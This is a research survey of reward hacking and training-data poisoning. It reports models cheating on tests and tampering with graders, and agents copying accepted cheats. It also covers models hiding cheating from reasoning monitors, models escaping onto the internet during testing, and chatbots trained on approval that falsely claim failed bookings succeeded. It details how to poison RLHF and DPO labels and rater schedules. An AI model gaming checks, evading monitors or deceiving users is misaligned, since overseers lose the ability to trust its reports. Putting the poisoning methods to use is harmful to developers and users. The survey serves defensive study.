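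Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no each time. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. It still planned to cheat in 80% of runs when told not to cheat, and in 70% when told not to reward hack. METR's tests don't train o3, so it probably learned to cheat from the rewards in its training.

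Newer models cheated too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, which asks agents to rebuild complex programs without seeing their source code. The software company Cursor used another model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on software repair tasks. That model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution.

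Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On five other test sets, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally rose from one release to the next among models before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The trend isn't universal, since Rogero cites one comparison in which more capable models cheated less.

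Models also exploit graders that are themselves models. OpenAI trained a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The company's chat models then began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. A seller would benefit if a reward model similarly gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the seller's brand. Agents can also learn to mislead human raters.

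### Effects outside the graded task

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models learned to cheat on programming tests, they also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and got less consistent results. In the most extreme of their runs without hints about the exploits, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials that gave it a reason to. On three other tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour was 5.5% or lower.

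A change to the training instructions may prevent these side effects. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to disobey instructions when it cheats. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat without the inoculation prompt scored 0.25 to 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Models trained with the prompt also learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

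Putting the same message into 56,000 training documents beforehand backfired. The models approved of reward hacking when asked about it, but scored 0.37 to 0.55 after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested, so the method may not work for every model.

### Planted weaknesses and accepted cheats

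An outsider could exploit reward hacking without altering any rewards. Suppose the outsider contributes a flawed check to a public testing library, and the shopping agent's developer uses it. The check accepts any order whose confirmation page has a "lowest price" badge. Training would then teach the agent to buy from whichever seller displays the badge, and the developer would find no forged scores. The flaws in the experiments above were accidental or introduced by the researchers, so the experiments show how readily models exploit flaws but don't show that attackers are planting them.

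An outsider could show trained agents a cheat that has already succeeded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how agents respond. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Agents were instructed to report a task they couldn't complete and were forbidden to write code to fit the tests.

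When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Two other OpenAI models reacted similarly to a single accepted cheat. After seeing one, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

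Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permitted. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the record also contains working code, which may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A teammate's warning helped much more before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

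The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in long game sessions, where a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

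Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Something similar happened without a planted cheater at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fake solutions and complained about them.

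To exploit this, an outsider must be able to add to something the agents share, such as a code repository. A cheat planted there is an adversarial input, because it changes what the agents read. Vaid's agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters, so an outsider would do better to reuse a cheat that an agent wrote. Widespread cheating would mostly amount to sabotage. To win a sale, the outsider would need a cheat that passes the check by buying from the right seller, and Vaid didn't test that kind. It is also unknown whether accepted cheats have a lasting effect if a developer later trains on them.

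### Protecting the grader

The most direct protection is to put the grader where the agent can't reach it. The developer can run it on a separate machine, from a clean copy, after the agent has finished. The correct answers need the same protection as the scoring code. Cursor now removes a project's history before the agent starts, restores it only for scoring, and controls the agent's access to the internet.

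Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold against increasingly capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out onto the internet during testing and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test sets. Rogero writes that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. OpenAI had earlier revoked their access to an internal system they were exploiting, but within days the models found another way to use it.

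Hidden tests stop an agent from passing by fitting its code to answers it can see. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes them. In *EvilGenie* (2025), hidden tests added little when a language model also reviewed the work for cheating, at least in clear cases. But agents can also learn to fool the reviewer, so using both checks is safer.

Developers can log every change to the scoring code and every file the agent opens. Rescoring a sample of the work with an untouched copy of the grader can expose tampering by the agent or by an outsider. METR advises fixing the flaw rather than punishing the model for using it. In experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, models lost reward when a monitor that read their reasoning caught them cheating. They kept cheating but stopped writing down their intentions, much as the REALab agent learned to evade its detector.

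If an outsider built a weakness into the grader from the start, a log of changes won't show it, and an untouched copy of the grader will have the same flaw. To find it, someone has to review the grader and the libraries it uses, or examine how the agent earns its scores. METR found many of o3's cheats by reading runs with unusually high scores. That method didn't work where scores had a ceiling, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check.

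## False ratings from annotators and users

A developer can check a grading program for planted flaws by reading it line by line. When people give the grades, the developer has no code to check, and an outsider can change the grades just by rating dishonestly.

### From votes to behaviour

The reward model in RLHF usually predicts people's preferences with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

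P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = r(A) − r(B)

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded votes most likely. For a single pair of answers, that gives

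d = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

Suppose answer A recommends the $425 seller and answer B recommends the $450 seller. A hundred honest raters split 60 to 40 for A, so d is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the $450 seller adds 25 false votes for B, the count becomes 60 to 65 and d falls to about −0.08. An intruder who can edit existing votes needs only 11 edits to make the count 49 to 51, because each edit moves a vote from A to B.

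Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to maximise

(average reward) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed and β is the weight of this penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(d/β). If β is 0.1, the honest votes multiply the odds by about 58, and the poisoned votes multiply them by 0.45. A model that began with no preference between the two answers would choose A 98% of the time after honest training and 31% of the time after the attack, although A's share of the vote fell only from 60% to 48%. With β at 1, the factor would fall only from 1.5 to 0.92.

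More honest votes on the same pair would reduce the effect of the false ones. If the honest count were 600 to 400, the 25 false votes would lower d only to 0.34. But honest votes on unrelated questions don't help, and in practice many pairs get a single vote. The reward model generalises from rated answers to similar ones, so a false vote can also affect answers that nobody has rated.

### Dishonest annotators

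In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who wants to plant a backdoor. They used a public set of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In some of these, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

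Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. It normally gave the less harmful answer the higher reward about 75% of the time, but this fell to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy didn't change.

To corrupt the language model itself, an attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. During reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a harmful answer on its own before it can earn the false reward. Poisoning 3% was enough if the model went through the reinforcement-learning stage twice, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic.

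Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training. Their backdoor helps a user who wants forbidden answers, but a seller could try to plant one with a trigger that makes the model recommend the seller's products.

A trigger isn't always necessary. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds new comparisons to a public dataset so that the trained model will praise or criticise a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. This attacker writes the answers as well as the ratings, so the attack is partly ordinary data poisoning. The added comparisons amounted to 1% of the original number in one dataset and 4.6% in the other.

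The poisoned reward models scored answers with the planted opinion above the original good answers in 80% to 95% of cases, on average across the names. The researchers then generated 32 answers to each prompt with the language model, used the reward model to select the best, trained the language model on the selected answers, and repeated this twice. They counted an attack as successful if the planted opinion became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of answers. 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of the final model's answers praised the chosen name.

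The owner of a model that praises Coca Cola in nearly every answer would soon notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target particular prompts instead, but they didn't test this. They found that when a reward model trained on clean data was used to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it picked few with the planted opinion until those made up most of the choices. A developer can therefore limit the damage by getting the data for the reward model and for fine-tuning from different sources.

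### Falsifying the ratings that matter most

An attacker who can see the dataset can choose which ratings to flip. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested attackers who flip existing labels to promote or demote one target. One simple method is to flip the labels on comparisons involving the answers most similar to the target.

On a dataset about harmful answers, flipping 0.3% of the labels made a reward model favour the target almost every time, even though a clean reward model scored that answer lowest. In a further test, a language model trained with a poisoned reward model chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were flipped, compared with under 1% without an attack. These results come from a single run on a dataset with many identical answers, which makes the attack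 easier.

A test with Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products is closer to the seller's situation. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and trained a recommendation model on them. The best attack succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with 1% of the comparisons flipped and every time with 5%. Against a simpler, linear reward model, the attacker had to flip 10% to succeed every time. In two simulated robot tasks, attempts to promote a bad behaviour succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% flipped. The share of false ratings an attacker needs therefore varies greatly from task to task.

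### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats an answer's reward as

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. Training fits these rewards to the votes with the same logistic formula as before.

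Each label pushes the model in proportion to how much it contradicts what the model has learned. Suppose the model already favours the honest winner of a comparison by a reward gap of 3. Another honest label widens the gap with a strength of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, while a false label narrows it with a strength of 0.95, which offsets about 20 honest ones. If the gap is zero, both labels push equally hard. An attacker therefore gains most by flipping the labels on comparisons where the model already favours the honest winner by the widest gap.

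In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the dataset that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned. They trained a model on the clean comparisons, found the comparisons with the largest reward gap, added a trigger to their prompts and flipped the preferences. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for answers from the poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after five passes through the data.

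| Share of comparisons poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison than standard RLHF, because false labels on 0.5% of comparisons were enough, while the earlier attack had needed 4% to 5%. The table supports this only for attackers who choose the comparisons well, since DPO also needed about 4% when they were picked at random. Choosing them well had not helped Rando and Tramèr much against a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. In that method the language model never trains on the false labels directly, so a label that strongly changes the reward model may still have little effect on the final agent.

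To choose the best comparisons to flip, the attacker also needs the whole dataset and a copy of the model trained on clean data. The best ones for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for two other models, so using a substitute model to choose them may not work. Making a model harmful was much harder without a trigger than with one. In that case, flipping a well-chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. A low β made the model more vulnerable, as the vote example suggests.

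*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker has to add to produce a chosen policy. The results suggest that the further this policy is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO limits the change compared with standard RLHF. An attacker may therefore find it easier to change a model slightly under DPO than under RLHF, but harder to change it a lot.

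In May 2026, an attack made the choice of labels more exact. In the example above, a flip replaces a push of 0.05 in one direction with a push of 0.95 in the other. Together these make 1, and they do so whatever the gap is. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved that in a simple class of models, each flip therefore shifts the slope of the training error by a fixed amount, vᵢ, throughout training. Training stops where the slope is zero. If the slope at the attacker's chosen policy is g, the attacker needs a set of flips for which

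Σvᵢ = −g

Finding the smallest such set is very hard in general, but a quick method often works. It repeatedly picks the comparison whose shift points most nearly in the direction still needed. In a test with 50 comparisons from Reddit votes, this method took about a ten-thousandth of a second to find the 7 label flips that produced the target policy. The researchers had built the target by flipping those 7 labels, so they knew a solution existed.

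The same mathematics can show that an attack is impossible. If no shift is longer than B and no two shifts have a cosine similarity above μ, then K flips can move the slope by at most

B√(K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 1 and μ = 0.2, ten flips can move it by at most 5.3, so they cannot reach any target that needs a larger move. But in a full-sized language model, the effect of a flip changes during training, so neither the attack nor the guarantee applies directly.

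### One user with a thumbs-up button

Unlike annotators, ordinary users don't have to be hired. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) examines what a single user can do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Such a user can rate the model's answers but can't write them.

Their attack has the model choose at random between an ordinary answer and a false one, and the user gives a thumbs-up to the false one. The randomness matters because there would be nothing to reward if the model never gave the false answer, and little for the rating to change if it always did. GPT-5 produced the false answer in 43% of trials, so this way of eliciting false answers also works on a much stronger model than the ones the researchers trained.

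Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from an attacker. In multiple-choice tests without the attacker's instructions, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 51% of the time, up from 5%. When the attacker had also included the question in each prompt, the rate was 65%. The model's general ability stayed about the same.

Results were less consistent on open questions. The model used an insecure setting in 60% of the programs it wrote, but it mostly didn't repeat the invented facts. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained false content. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than teaching it something new.

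Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings. The researchers say this is because honest ratings mostly concern other questions and don't contradict the attacker's. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data.

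The training method mattered more than the paper acknowledges. The main results come from KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers. Under DPO, another training method, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. These effects are several times smaller than those under KTO, though the paper calls them comparable.

The attack also depends on how a provider uses feedback. The experiment assumes that the provider trains directly on users' ratings, keeps the manipulative prompts in the data, and doesn't limit how many ratings one person can contribute. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o as evidence that companies train on user feedback. But in a set of a million ratings, 200 would be 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the smallest share they tested. A provider could delete prompts that tell the model which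 answers to choose from.

### Raters who exaggerate

Standard RLHF pools raters' votes, which rewards a rater for exaggerating a real preference, even if nobody has bribed them. Under the logistic formula, a rater with a mild preference sometimes votes against it, so one who always votes the same way appears to have a very strong preference. Suppose two raters each judge 100 similar pairs. One prefers the $425 answer 60 times, and the other prefers the $450 answer 55 times. Together, their votes favour the $425 answer by 105 to 95. If the second rater instead votes for the $450 answer every time, that answer wins by 140 to 60.

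Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that is close to strategyproof. It estimates rewards for each rater separately and combines them using the median. Suppose four raters have reward gaps of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 in favour of the $425 answer, and a fifth reports −5. The average is −0.68, so the fifth rater gets their way by exaggerating. The median is 0.4, and would still be 0.4 if the fifth rater had reported −0.2.

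Wojtowicz and colleagues proved two other rules are fully strategyproof. One has the raters vote separately on each decision the agent faces and counts only which option each rater prefers, not how strongly. The other picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. The proofs assume the developer already knows the preferences each rater wants to report, but in practice it has to estimate them from noisy votes.

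These rules remove the benefit of exaggerating, but they don't stop a seller from creating fake accounts. If three of five accounts are fake, the seller controls the median. If the developer picks a rater at random, a seller with 5% of the accounts decides the result 5% of the time.

### Limits, repeated ratings and filters

The simplest protection against one very active account is to cap its influence. If all 25 false votes in the first example came from one account and the developer counts only one vote per account, the result is 60 to 41 and the reward gap is 0.38, almost the honest value. The seller would then need 25 accounts to have the same effect, so the protection depends on how well the developer controls who can open an account or get hired.

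A developer can also have several annotators rate each comparison and use the majority verdict. Suppose 5% of annotators are dishonest and all the honest ones agree. If three annotators are randomly assigned to each comparison, dishonest ones form a majority only 0.7% of the time, but the developer pays for three times as many ratings.

But honest raters often disagree, and then a single dishonest one can change the result. If each honest rater independently gives the better verdict 75% of the time, a majority of three will give it 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with a rater who always votes the other way lowers that to 56%. Majority voting works best where the right answer is clear, which is also where a developer least needs human judgment.

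Rando and Tramèr also mention having one person write each prompt and another rate the answers. In the dataset they used, the same person did both, which let an attacker pair a trigger with a false label. A lone attacker can't do this when the tasks are split.

Automatic filters have done poorly. Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences, including methods that remove statistical outliers or the comparisons that fit the model worst. None worked consistently, and on the dataset about harmful answers the attack still succeeded nearly every time. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a method for separating poisoned pictures from clean ones using a network's internal representation of them. It didn't separate poisoned comparisons from clean ones, even when 5% of the data was poisoned. A false rating adds no strange text to the data, and it may look just like an unusual opinion.

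A developer can compute a certified bound on the effect of false ratings without identifying them. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each false entry accordingly. The developer assumes that at most a certain share of entries are false and that each lies within an allowed range. A running average of product ratings from 1 to 5 is a simple example. If honest ratings average 4 and 5% of all ratings are false, the attacker lowers the average most by submitting a 1 each time. The expected long-run average is then 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85, and changing the timing of the false ratings cannot lower it further.

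Bose and colleagues derive bounds for a wider range of harms and use them to choose how cautiously a system should learn. They work out the details for averages and for linear classifiers, which sort inputs using a weighted sum. Learning a linear reward from comparisons is closely related, but a reward model built on a large language model is far more complex, and they leave such extensions to future work.

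### Consistent liars and sincere minorities

A developer that filters out raters who often disagree with the majority could remove sincere raters along with the bribed ones. Older users, for example, might sincerely prefer a seller with telephone support even at $450.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish raters who disagree with other people from raters who contradict themselves. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about. In a 1964 study of political attitudes, for example, some respondents gave almost random answers when asked the same question months later. Such inconsistent raters add noise, but a minority with stable views would pass a consistency test because they give the same answers again.

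The choice of filter can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the inconsistent raters weren't just adding random errors that cancel out. It's unclear from these figures whether the new verdicts were more accurate, or how many members of minorities the filter removed.

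A consistency test also does little against a deliberate attacker, because an annotator bribed by the $450 seller can favour that seller every time and look like someone with firm opinions. Comparing raters is more likely to expose the bribe, but it also casts suspicion on annotators who sincerely hold minority views. Ratings alone may not distinguish bribed annotators from sincere ones, so a developer would need other evidence, such as whether several accounts belong to the same person or whether an annotator's unusual votes all benefit one company.

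## Steering honest raters

An outsider can shape what the agent learns even when every rating is sincere, by deciding who judges which answers or by changing what people believe before they judge. Looking for bribes and duplicate accounts doesn't help detect this.

If older raters tend to prefer the $450 seller for its telephone support, whoever schedules the raters could send them most of the comparisons between that seller and the $425 seller, and give younger raters other questions. Nobody lies and everyone does the same amount of work, but the agent learns to favour the $450 seller.

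### Choosing who judges what

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies this kind of scheduling. In its simplest example, there are two chatbot answers, one about health and one about politics, and Alice and Bob each have time to judge the safety of one. Suppose Alice calls 70% of health answers and 20% of political answers unsafe, while Bob calls 30% of health answers and 60% of political answers unsafe. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the expected number of unsafe verdicts is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If they swap, it is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, even though each person still judges one answer and each answer still gets one judgment.

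With more people, let mᵢₚ be 1 if person i judges answer p and 0 otherwise. The organisation fixes

Σₚ mᵢₚ = rᵢ for every person, and Σᵢ mᵢₚ = kₚ for every answer

where rᵢ is the person's workload and kₚ is the number of people who judge the answer, called its panel size. It may also fix how many judges come from each demographic group. Within these limits, the scheduler chooses the assignment that maximises

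Σ mᵢₚŷᵢₚ, summed over all people and answers

where ŷᵢₚ is the predicted chance that person i will call answer p unsafe. A scheduler who wants fewer unsafe verdicts minimises the same sum.

The limits do prevent a scheduler from giving more work to strict raters. If Bob were 30 percentage points stricter than Alice on both topics, swapping their tasks would leave the expected total unchanged. The scheduler gains only when raters disagree more about some topics than others.

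The scheduler assigns work using predictions based only on past judgments. A statistical model first uses an answer's content to estimate how the whole group would rate it. The scheduler then adjusts that estimate for each person, based on how far their past ratings of similar answers differed from the group estimate. The adjustment is small for someone who has rated few similar answers.

Liu and colleagues tested this on existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. They simulated limited workloads by using only some of each person's recorded judgments. In the chatbot tests, they trained a small language model on the selected judgments and counted how many new answers it flagged as unsafe. The table compares a scheduler designed to get more verdicts of "unsafe" with the average of six random assignments under the same workload limits.

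| Raters | Answers judged for training | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 104, first selection | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 | 104, second selection | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 144 | 144 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 | 432 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two rows use different selections from the same dataset, so a shift of 63 points is not typical. The interval in the last row includes zero, and an earlier comparison with only two random assignments gave a change of −5.5 points. In that test, models trained on different random assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions on average, so the scheduler's effect is hard to separate from chance.

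The results were steadier for 48 people's ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked. Each person judged 18 videos, and each video received three ratings. Scheduling for high ratings raised the share of new videos that the trained model flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points, and scheduling for low ratings cut it by 9.5, with neither interval including zero. The model steered towards low ratings had only about 1% more squared error than models trained on random assignments, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the interference. The model steered towards high ratings had 16% more.

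To check that the effect came from matching people to content, Liu and colleagues shuffled the record of which past videos each person had rated unusually high or low. The average scores of the two steered models had differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale, and shuffling removed this gap. The gap was also smaller, at 2.3 points, when the scheduler could link only 16 past ratings to each person instead of all 288.

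A scheduler can't create opinions that nobody holds. For 30 of the 144 chatbot answers in the test, no permitted panel could have produced an unsafe majority. Where reassigning honest raters could produce a chosen set of majorities, it took at most twice as many changes as falsifying votes would have. Liu and colleagues also constructed cases in which reassignment takes far more changes than falsification.

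The trained models only scored items, much as a reward model does. The researchers didn't use them to train an agent, and that step might weaken the effect. Rando and Tramèr, for example, needed about ten times as many false labels to corrupt a language model as to corrupt its reward model.

### Fixing part of the schedule in advance

An organisation can limit the scheduler's influence by using a public rule that ignores past judgments to make some of the assignments. Liu and colleagues used such a rule for 432 of the 864 video assignments and let the scheduler make the rest. The gap between the two steered models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and with another type of neural network, from 9.0 to 3.5.

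Both gaps shrank by about 61%, although the rule fixed only half of the assignments. Each fixed assignment also takes a panel place and part of someone's workload, which can rule out other assignments the scheduler wanted. The organisation still collects every judgment it planned. Fixing the whole schedule would remove the scheduler's influence entirely, but nobody could adjust it for people's availability or expertise.

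For the chatbot data, the researchers calculated how much a scheduler who knew everyone's judgments could change the share of unsafe verdicts. In the test with 144 answers, the highest and lowest possible shares were 72 percentage points apart. Fixing half the assignments reduced the gap to 33 points.

Liu and colleagues also tried sorting items into groups with similar content and fixing how many items each rater judged from each group. This reduced the gap between the steered video models by about 2 points compared with arbitrary groups. It didn't help with the chatbot data, and in one selection it left the steered models' unsafe-flag rates 24 points further apart than arbitrary groups did. Such quotas may not help unless the groups match the topics on which raters disagree. Since the scheduler relies on past ratings, keeping those ratings from whoever assigns the work may be a simpler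 precaution.

### Agents that mislead their raters

A seller could also change honest raters' opinions, perhaps with advertisements claiming that the $425 seller sends counterfeits. Raters who believe this will mark down answers that recommend that seller's cheaper offer. The agent can have a similar effect on raters without any seller's help if training rewards it for misleading people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with users simulated by language models. They repeatedly trained a chatbot, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more conversations like the best-rated sixteenth and fewer like the worst-rated sixteenth. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot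 admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which would leave a user who believed it sincerely satisfied.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about habits such as gambling or drug use, and some of them gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while giving the others proper advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were of the first kind.

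Such a small group can matter because the chatbot can treat users differently. Suppose encouraging a bad habit raises a susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9 but lowers anyone else's from 8 to 3. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that never encourages bad habits averages 7.92, and one that always does averages 3.12. One that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02, so training favours telling the two groups apart.

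In the main experiment, the chatbot could read a description of each user, which sometimes mentioned traits such as gullibility. But it could also learn from less obvious clues. In a version where half the users were susceptible and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, it learned to use the colour to tell them apart. When the users were indistinguishable at the start, it relied on how they replied, and gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

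The result resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a type of person, although no attacker planted it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores on these tests were the same as before training.

### Safety training and outside vetoes

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer think the problem was solved.

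The researchers then added a veto over the users' ratings, using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a stand-in for human annotators. It discarded conversations it classified as harmful, so a user's approval could no longer reinforce them. The four versions used different instructions or scales, or trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

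In the booking task, the judge's veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful. In the therapy setting, the veto removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

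Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers gave it a private space to think before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments show that such behaviour can develop, but they don't measure how often it occurs with real users. The booking tool failed every time, and in one setting the researchers made harmful choices lead to better ratings. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF led models to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

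### Products trained on approval

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

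The update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' response. The company later said it would add such a test and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

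OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. An experiment at Meta gives a clearer comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' approval. They measured approval by heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand.

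In a live test, putting a small weight on the reward for hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version without the reward, and the larger weight hurt helpfulness more. Han and colleagues also found that training too strongly for hearts made the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so a model can collect more of them by saying an affectionate goodbye.

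People may sincerely approve of answers that impair their judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 participants discussed a real personal conflict with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

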